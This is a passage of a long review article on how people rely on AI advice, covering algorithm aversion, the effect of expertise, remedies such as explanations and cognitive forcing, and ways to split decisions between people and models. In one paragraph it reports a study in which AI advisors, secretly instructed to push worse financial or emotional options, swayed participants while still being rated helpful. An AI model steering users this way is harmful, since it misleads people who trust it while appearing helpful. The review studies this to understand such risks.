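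The analysts probably did better work with the agent than they would have without it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. But analysts weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI. All 50 in the trial had an agent, and only the options it favoured were randomized. The people who worked without AI may have differed in skill or motivation, so the agent may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a gap that large makes it hard to argue that analysts should work without AI.

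The trial was also small and used one invented problem, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. None of these weaknesses could easily produce an effect of 72 points. They matter more for the smaller estimates and for identifying who is most susceptible.

### Is it over-reliance if both options are defensible?

Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that the usual definitions of over-reliance assume there is a right answer. Without one, we can't say that any analyst in the trial followed wrong advice. If two methods are equally good, accepting the agent's suggestion saves time without making the result worse, much like accepting a colleague's. The trial only compared agents that favoured different options, so it can't show whether a human colleague would have had less influence.

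But the cooperative's board would have wanted more than a defensible analysis. People hire an expert because her knowledge should help her tell which option is more suitable. If she would have accepted the opposite argument just as readily, her agreement is weak evidence of which option is better. The board might also treat her recommendation as independent confirmation of the agent's, when it mostly reflects a coin flip. And if many analysts use an agent with the same preference, their agreement will look like a consensus of experts.

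So "deference" describes these results better than "over-reliance". No single choice was a mistake, but the analysts were a much weaker check on the agent than a reader of their reports would have assumed.

Another experiment from 2026 shows that people can be steered in a similar way when one option really is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the study, in which 233 people rated four options for dealing with a financial or emotional problem before and after talking to an AI advisor. The researchers had designed one option to be the best. Advisors secretly instructed to promote a worse one raised the odds of preferring it by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisors helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral advisor, which shows that user satisfaction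 is a poor way to detect bad advice. Unlike Anthropic's agent, these advisors were instructed to work against the user, so the study is better evidence about manipulation than about ordinary mistakes.

### When people reject good advice

People also abandon models that are better than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this behaviour in *Algorithm Aversion*. In some of their experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do from information in their applications, then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Only some participants had seen how the model's forecasts turned out before they chose.

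Participants who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it, even though it made smaller errors than people did. Many rejected it even after seeing it beat the human forecaster. Participants also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes, perhaps partly because they thought people were better at learning from mistakes and at spotting unusually promising students.

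A model's mistakes are useful evidence about whether to use it only when compared with the mistakes the alternative would make. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and a doctor is wrong in 30. She will see the model's 20 mistakes, some in cases she got right, and each may feel like a good reason to stop using it, even though switching to her own judgement would add ten mistakes.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. They gave participants identical numerical advice on tasks such as guessing a person's weight from a photograph, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants relied on the advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment they moved about 45% of the way towards that advice, while people usually move only about 30% of the way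 towards someone else's.

Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues found appreciation among participants who mostly had no record of the algorithm's mistakes, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had seen such a record. The preference for algorithms in Logg and colleagues' work also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, as doctors and judges often do, instead of between an algorithm's and a stranger's.

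People's willingness to follow a model also depends on the task. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't require considering an individual's circumstances. When either condition is missing, they tend to prefer a human. This may help explain why someone would accept a computer's estimate of a share price but want a person to decide on a medical treatment. But these beliefs can be wrong. For example, a statistical model may predict a patient's response to treatment better than a doctor who knows the patient well.

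Uncertainty can make people reject a model even when they know that it is better on average. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* that the difference between a perfect forecast and a small miss feels bigger than an equal difference between two large misses. For example, a model might always be off by 4, while a person is exactly right 30% of the time and off by 8 the rest of the time. The model is better on average, because the person's average error is 5.6, but somebody who cares mostly about being exactly right will still choose the person. That choice is reasonable in a contest where only a perfect guess wins, but bad for a hospital that needs to keep its average error low.

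People don't always lose trust in a model permanently after seeing it make mistakes. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study must have seen many wrong flags from the AI by their second year, yet they rejected fewer of its flags that year than in their first. Unlike participants in a single experiment, they had also seen thousands of scans from which they could judge how often the AI was right.

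### Does expertise protect people?

Experts are sometimes better at noticing when a model is wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Participants with more data-science expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output.

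Experience had a more ambiguous effect in the pathology experiment. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1 and sorted participants into four groups by years of experience. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, so it was about 0.18 lower in the most experienced group than in the least experienced. Lower reliance isn't necessarily better, because an experienced pathologist who trusts her own eye will reject some right estimates as well as some wrong ones. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experience could lead people to underuse accurate advice.

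Logg and colleagues found that professionals who made forecasts as part of their work gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. In Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges, those who improved on the risk tool were likewise no more experienced than the rest.

In other studies, experts were about as easy to influence as anyone else. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study made the same mistakes as the public. IT之家 reports that none of research experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in Anthropic's trial, although its 50 participants were too few to rule out a moderate effect. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the prices on property listings. The false prices influenced estate agents with an average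 of seven to nine years' experience as much as they influenced students. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but most of the agents said they had relied on the property's features.

A tool can even harm skilled people's decisions more than other people's. The Transmitter also reports a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Their performance had further to fall than that of less skilled readers, because they would have found many of those cancers without it. Six readers are too few to support a general rule, but the result fits the idea that a tool helps only if it adds to what its user already knows.

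Expertise seems to help most when it gives people a practical way to test an answer. A data scientist can run an agent's code on a simple case and see whether the result makes sense, but a pathologist with ten seconds cannot test an estimate of 30% in a similar way, because counting the cells would take far too long. Even when checking is possible, it takes time. The experts in the study by Ma and colleagues finished less of the test, so an employer who looked only at how much each applicant had finished would have ranked them lower.

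## What reduces over-reliance?

People may follow wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort, so designers can try to make checking easier, usually by having the model explain its answer. Other remedies make people think before they see the advice, or show them which advice is more likely to be wrong. A remedy can lower over-reliance just by making people follow the model less, so it matters whether they also get better at telling good advice from bad.

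### Explanations that people can check

Early experiments did not support the hope that explanations would help people spot an AI's wrong answers by showing the bad reasoning behind them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people three kinds of task and an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

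Vasconcelos and colleagues think this happened because the explanations were no easier to check than the questions. Reading an AI's argument about a passage of text takes about as much effort as reading the passage. In the first of their maze studies, 340 people chose among four exits with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. The path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

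On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and got more answers right overall. Checking whether a path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size. In later studies, explanations that took less effort to check, such as a highlighted path rather than a written list of turns, reduced over-reliance more.

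Explanations can help people tell good advice from bad, but these had an unusual advantage because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A typical explanation of a risk score lists the factors that raised it. It can correctly list a fast heart rate as a factor that raised a patient's sepsis score even if the patient doesn't have sepsis. The explanation describes the model's calculation and gives the doctor no new evidence about the patient.

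Showing people the evidence itself may work better. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants could open the sources behind an AI's verdict on a claim. They consistently used the sources to check the AI, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the sources when the explanation seemed thin or flawed, so a fluent but mistaken explanation may not prompt them to check.

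*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined comparisons covering 7,706 participants and found that, on average, explanations improved performance only slightly over AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small average may overstate the benefit.

### Answering before seeing the advice

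A designer can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking, an approach psychologists call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such measures with 199 online workers. One made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. The table shows how well people chose which ingredient to remove.

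| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly in about 72% of cases without forcing and 67% with it. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first is better than waiting.

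Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding alone.

Forcing takes time, and users may not like it. A 30-second wait adds 25 minutes to a day with 50 decisions. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones. Average ratings of trust and willingness to use the system fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. But the more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. A hospital that chose software based on doctors' preferences could therefore end up with the version that misleads them most.

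The benefit also depends on the user. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it more, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% when the advice was wrong. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice, especially among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

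### When less reliance makes decisions worse

The meal experiment shows a difficulty that affects every remedy. Let q be the share of cases in which the model is right. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − q) × gain when the advice is wrong − q × loss when the advice is right.

With forcing, people gained 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. Suppose those two effects stayed the same while the model's accuracy changed:

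| Model's accuracy | Change in the person's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | +7.0 points |
| 75%, as in the experiment | +1.0 point |
| 90% | −2.6 points |
| 95% | −3.8 points |

The same remedy helps users of a poor model and harms users of a good one. This holds even though forcing made people somewhat more selective, since their accuracy fell less when the advice was right than it rose when the advice was wrong. A remedy that makes people equally less willing to follow all advice does worse. In a yes-or-no task with a model that is right 95% of the time, people who follow it ten percentage points less often, whether it is right or wrong, lose 9.5 points of overall accuracy by rejecting right advice and gain only 0.5 by rejecting wrong advice.

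Counting all errors equally can be a mistake, though. At 95% accuracy, forcing would still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice did more than five times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That could be true of a model whose rare errors lead clinicians to send patients with sepsis home.

Some remedies mainly shift reliance up or down. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommends an answer with one that acts as a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate lowered over-reliance but raised under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or poorly. A third version, which analysed the options without recommending one, reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, but only when the AI performed poorly.

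### Confidence that tracks the model's errors

If people knew which advice was likely to be wrong, they could follow the rest without hesitation. Many systems therefore show a confidence figure with each answer, but even a well-calibrated figure can be useless for identifying the answers likely to be wrong.

Suppose two models are each right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor alone is right in 70% of any group of those cases. The first model gives a confidence of 80% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor can do no better than always follow it and get 80 right. The second model gives 98% in 50 cases and gets 49 of them right, and gives 62% in the other 50 and gets 31 right. It is equally well calibrated, but the doctor can follow it in the first 50 cases and use her own judgement in the rest, which gets 49 + 35 = 84 right.

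Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call what the second model has metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. In their experiment, 110 people watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. They gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. Each person worked with one of five AIs:

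| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The first four AIs were equally accurate, so the rise from 67% to 78% shows that people used the confidence figures to choose when to follow the advice. With the fourth AI, people did much better than they or the AI did alone. The AI in the last row was wrong almost half the time, and a buyer comparing accuracy alone would have ranked it last, but people made better decisions with it than with three of the more accurate AIs.

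This is the clearest evidence for any of the remedies, but the conditions were favourable. People learned the right answer after each of 100 rounds, so they could find out how reliable the confidence figures were. Few real models have a sensitivity close to 0.99, and it is hard to raise once a model is finished. Recalibration leaves sensitivity unchanged if the scores stay in the same order, so improving it usually means changing how engineers build or train the model.

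Showing people the AI's confidence doesn't always help either. One version of the meal experiment displayed it whenever the AI was uncertain, and people did no better than with the explanation alone.

### Advice from several models

Agreement between models can also indicate how much confidence an answer deserves. If three models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, all three agree on 37% of questions, and the answers they agree on are right 93% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every question and are still right only 70% of the time.

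Tsuchiya and Baba gave people one, three or five models to help them make predictions, chosen so that the models' predictions varied. Having three models instead of one raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% when people predicted strangers' incomes, and from about 64% to 68% when they predicted whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. It made no significant difference when they predicted reoffending. Five models were no better than three.

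People paid close attention to whether the models agreed. In the income task with three models, people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 90% of the time when the models were unanimous and 46% of the time when they were split. But people whose first answer was correct stuck with it against wrong advice only 21% of the time when the models were unanimous, compared with 60% when they were split.

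In each situation the two rates add up to about 1, as they would if people switched at random. So people hardly distinguished right from wrong advice within the unanimous cases or within the split ones. Their accuracy improved because they followed the models more when the models agreed, and unanimous models were usually right. When four of the five models agreed, people were still more accurate than before the advice, but a three-to-two split didn't improve their accuracy in any task.

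### Advice broken down by type of evidence

People respond to agreement between verdicts even when it is uninformative. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. A language model gave each participant an overall verdict based on the car's photographs and technical details. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on each source alone. The researchers hoped that conflicting separate verdicts would prompt people to look more closely.

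| What people saw | Right decisions | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations too | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

The share of correct decisions, which the researchers call appropriate reliance, rose by about five points, but people became worse at rejecting wrong advice. Accuracy rose because they followed the model more, and it was right 75% of the time. Copying it every time would have raised accuracy even further. The same display would have lowered accuracy if the model had usually been wrong.

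Without explanations, the breakdown raised the share of right decisions only to 63.1%, and its average effect was too small to rule out chance. When the two separate verdicts agreed, people who saw them overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who didn't. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the model was right equally often whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. Participants didn't know this, and it was reasonable for them to trust the model more when the verdicts agreed, because in many real systems agreement does indicate a more reliable answer. But both verdicts came from the same model, so the same flaw could make both wrong. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users how much less reliable the overall verdict is in those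 cases. This would work only if the model is wrong more often when the verdicts conflict, which a developer can check on past cases.

### Models that sometimes give no advice

A system can also withhold a model's recommendation when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the model would be wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and the system withholds 20 recommendations, including 8 of the wrong ones. The user then sees two wrong recommendations instead of 10, but loses 12 correct ones. This requires a model that tends to be less certain when it is wrong, as does a useful confidence figure.

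Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how withholding some advice affects people's response to the rest. They gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. One group always received advice from an AI. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input would be useful, and it gave them no advice on two of the middle questions. In fact, the researchers picked those two questions at random. They then compared how often people in each group changed their answers to match the AI's advice on the last two questions.

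Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance of the AI's advice was 38.2% when it always advised and 53.3% when it sometimes gave no advice. Among the rest, acceptance was 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-rated skill mattered, but how often people's first answers were right did not.

Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept confident users from becoming less willing to accept it. When their first answers were wrong, confident users who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Acceptance did not decline this way among those whose AI sometimes gave no advice. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another, and confident users did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice. But their analysis links only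 about 2 of the 15 percentage points to reported effort, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

All of the AI's advice in this experiment was sound, so the experiment tested under-reliance and can't show whether gaps in the advice help people catch errors. Gaps might make people worse at catching errors if they think that any advice they do get must be reliable. A real abstaining model would give wrong advice less often, but users who trusted it more might follow a larger share of the wrong advice that remained.

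### Feedback on outcomes

People can learn when to follow a model if they find out how its advice turned out, but in most experiments they don't. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies had a condition where participants learned the right answers.

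Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people working with an AI with that of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The results are in standard deviations, and a negative figure means that the combination did worse:

| | Difference from the better one alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
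| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows may help explain why explanations have had disappointing results. A person who never learns the right answer can't tell which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes. With feedback, she might notice that the model does badly whenever its explanation relies on one particular measurement.

None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain its apparent effect. The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had question-by-question data, people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had an informative signal. Feedback therefore seems to help only when people also have such a signal, for example a good confidence figure. The dot experiment provided both.

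Outside the laboratory, good feedback can be hard to get. A doctor gets the result of a urine culture in a few days, but a judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Even immediate outcomes can mislead, as they did for the physicians who kept trusting an AI's meaningless labels. Those physicians needed to compare treated and untreated patients under each label, which a hospital's software could do for them.

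Teaching people about bias in general works less well than intervening when they make a decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which measures taken at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about common errors.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Fewer wrong answers accepted when checking is much easier than the task; otherwise little gain | Reading time; can make wrong advice more convincing | Mazes, law school questions, used cars |
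| Answering first, waiting or asking for advice | Wrong advice followed 48% of the time, down from 64%; no overall gain in accuracy | Time; users find the system more complex | Ingredients in meals |
| Confidence that tracks errors | Accuracy of 78%, up from 67%, through better choice of advice | May require retraining the model | Coloured dots |
| Several models | Gain of 3 to 4 points in two of three tasks | More to read; unanimous errors are harder to resist | Income, dating, reoffending |
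| Advice broken down by evidence | With explanations, 5 points more right decisions, but fewer errors caught | False reassurance when the parts agree | Used cars |
| Withholding some advice | Confident users accept more of the rest | Loses some right advice; may put off other users | Personal finance |
| Feedback on outcomes | Better joint performance, though no study randomized it | Needs prompt and reliable outcomes | 74 varied studies |

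We can't rank the remedies by the sizes of these effects, because the tasks, models and measures all differed. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a language model's advice, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages, on law school questions and numerical estimates. It warns that results from one task may not hold for another. A hospital considering any of these remedies would need to test it on its own cases, including enough where the advice is wrong, and count separately how often doctors accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

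## How should judgement be divided between people and models?

Under most of the remedies so far, a model still gives advice and a person makes the decision. An organisation can also change this arrangement, for example by letting the model decide some cases alone or by combining the person's answer with the model's using a fixed rule. Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how well people and models now perform together, compared with each alone.

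### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October 2026 with AI agents doing nearly all the work under rules the researchers had set in advance. One agent followed citations to and from papers the system had already accepted, which produced 15,495 records. Another read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. A third looked for the full papers, kept 420, and copied out 1,955 results. The system repeats the search on a schedule, so its averages will change as new experiments appear.

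Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 means an average gain of 5.3 points.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
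| The better of people and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two analyses found the same pattern even though they share almost no studies. The newer one covers only generative AI, such as language models, while most of the systems in the older one were simpler classifiers.

The −0.35 is less certain than the 0.53. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and without eight unusual ones the figure shrinks to −0.20. The comparison also puts the combination at a disadvantage, because the researchers used the same results to identify the better performer. Even if a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by luck, and the combination is compared with that higher score.

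Results also varied widely. In both of the newer comparisons, about 93% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. A hospital can't judge from an average over such different tasks whether its own doctors should use a particular model.

In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than either alone when people were the stronger party (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on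 it.

### When can a person and a model beat both?

Suppose a person and a model answer the same yes-or-no questions, and whenever they agree, their shared answer stands. The final answers can then differ from either party's own only where the two disagree, and in each disagreement exactly one of them is right. The final answers are more accurate than the model's if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where her answer is chosen, and more accurate than the person's if the model is right in more than half of those where its answer is chosen. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that these two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for complementarity, meaning final answers more accurate than either party's own.

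They then checked seven sets of decisions by clinicians, who gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and decided again:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own answer against the AI: right / wrong | Switched to the AI's answer: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
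| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |

When clinicians switched to the AI's answer, they were usually right to do so in all seven tasks. In the first four, however, they were wrong more often than right when they stuck to their own answer, and there the combination did worse than the AI. (Clinicians sometimes abandoned an answer on which they and the AI agreed, so Campagner and colleagues also prove a more general version of the conditions.)

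Complementarity appeared only in the three tasks where clinicians alone were better than the AI, as the 2024 analysis would predict. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts fit that explanation poorly. On the knee scans, clinicians overruled the AI 440 times and deferred to it 67 times, so the clinicians' main problem was overruling it in the wrong cases.

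Decisions that always follow the person or the model, whichever is more accurate overall, can be no more accurate than that one alone. Doing better requires further information about which is right in a particular case.

### The model advises and the person decides

Usually, people have to judge for themselves when to trust the model. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do this in ten existing datasets covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, online reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and rearrest. When the AI contradicted people's first answer and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time.

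In a hypothetical type of case, the model is right 70% of the time and the person 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 such cases, both are right in 56, only the person in 24, only the model in 14, and neither in 6. At the rates that Berger and colleagues found, the person corrects about five of her mistakes after seeing the model's advice and abandons about five right answers. She finishes with 80 right, the same as she would have got alone.

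### Deferral

Under deferral, a model decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the best rule for avoiding errors is to pass on a case when the person is more likely than the model to be right. Her time also has a cost, so the rule becomes

defer when: person's chance of being right − cost of her time > model's chance of being right.

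Suppose an organisation would accept five extra errors per 100 cases to spare a person from deciding them. In the invented case, the person's 80% chance of being right then counts as 75%, which is still above the model's 70%, so the system defers to the person. If the model were 78% likely to be right, the system would use the model's decision even though the person is slightly more accurate. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) applies the same reasoning to several experts with different fees. The system chooses whoever has the lowest expected cost, counting both errors and the fee.

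The system learns these probabilities from past cases that include both the expert's decision and the right answer. Older methods, going back to 1970, handed over any case in which the model's confidence fell below a fixed level, regardless of who would receive it. Mozannar and Sontag train the model to work with a particular expert. A simple model that can't learn every kind of case can then specialise in those the expert finds hard, and leave her the ones where she has knowledge the model lacks.

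The rule treats the person's accuracy as fixed, but deferral can change it. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. A doctor who receives the deferred cases therefore sees a much higher proportion of collapsed lungs than there is among all the X-rays taken at the hospital.

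To test whether this matters, Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People whose images were mostly of one type, whether smooth or not smooth, were less accurate on that type than people with a balanced set. The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect a mixture and start to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row, as students do in multiple-choice exams. If so, telling people what mix to expect would be an easy remedy to try.

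People also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that tracks how much work it has already given a person and treats her accuracy as first rising with practice and then falling. If the person's accuracy in the invented case fell to 74% late in a shift, it would count as 69% after subtracting five points for her time, and the case would stay with the model.

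Deferral also wastes information, because it uses only one party's answer in each case. For example, a patient might need treatment if exactly one of two signs is present, where each sign is present half the time, independently of the other. If the doctor can observe only the first sign and the model receives only the second as input, either would be right only half the time, but someone who knew both signs would always be right. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) uses a similar example to argue that a system should ask the expert for what she knows and use it in the model's prediction.

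### Independent answers combined by a rule

A fixed rule can use both answers without requiring the person to judge the model. Berger and colleagues tested one called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a model each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. When errors are unrelated and both people are equally accurate,

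accuracy = h × m + h × (1 − m) × h + (1 − h) × m × h,

where h is each person's accuracy and m is the model's. The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With h = 0.8 and m = 0.7, the result is 0.56 + 0.192 + 0.112, or 86.4%. The second person has to step in for 38 of every 100 cases. The last column below subtracts five points for each case a person decides, averaged over all cases.

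| Arrangement | Right answers per 100 cases | Human decisions per 100 cases | Score after the cost of people's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Person alone, as deferral recommends here | 80 | 100 | 75 |
| Person with the model's advice | 80 | 100 | 75 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 86.4 | 138 | 79.5 |

Some cases are hard for everyone, so real errors overlap more than this and the gains should be smaller in practice. Across the ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements, the tree was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice. It did better in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases.

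The tree did better because the tiebreaker, a second person, had no first answer to defend. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it about half as often. The tree was worse at stopping the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tiebreaker sided with the first person only 47% of the time, whereas people who saw the advice kept their right answer 80% of the time. In 100 typical cases, the tree gained about eight right answers in the first situation and lost about four in the second.

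The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the tree uses more human work, and two people with AI advice might also do better than one. Berger and colleagues also simulated the tree from answers that people had already given alone, rather than running it live, and a real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and a model had disagreed. The tree also needs competent people. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time. Hospitals could have only senior doctors break ties, and those doctors would then see only the disputed cases.

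Another kind of rule gives an answer more weight when the person or model giving it is more confident. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) used one in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models were given two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results, and asked which was real. A logistic regression then combined their confidence-weighted answers, using a weight for each source estimated from other cases.

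The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, yet adding a neuroscientist's answer improved every combination of models. Yáñez and colleagues give two reasons: people and models both tended to be more accurate when they were more confident, and different questions were hard for each. They chose models that were only a little better than people because they expected people to add less to a far better model. Models have improved a lot since Llama 2, so adding a person's answer may now help less.

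### Narrowing the options

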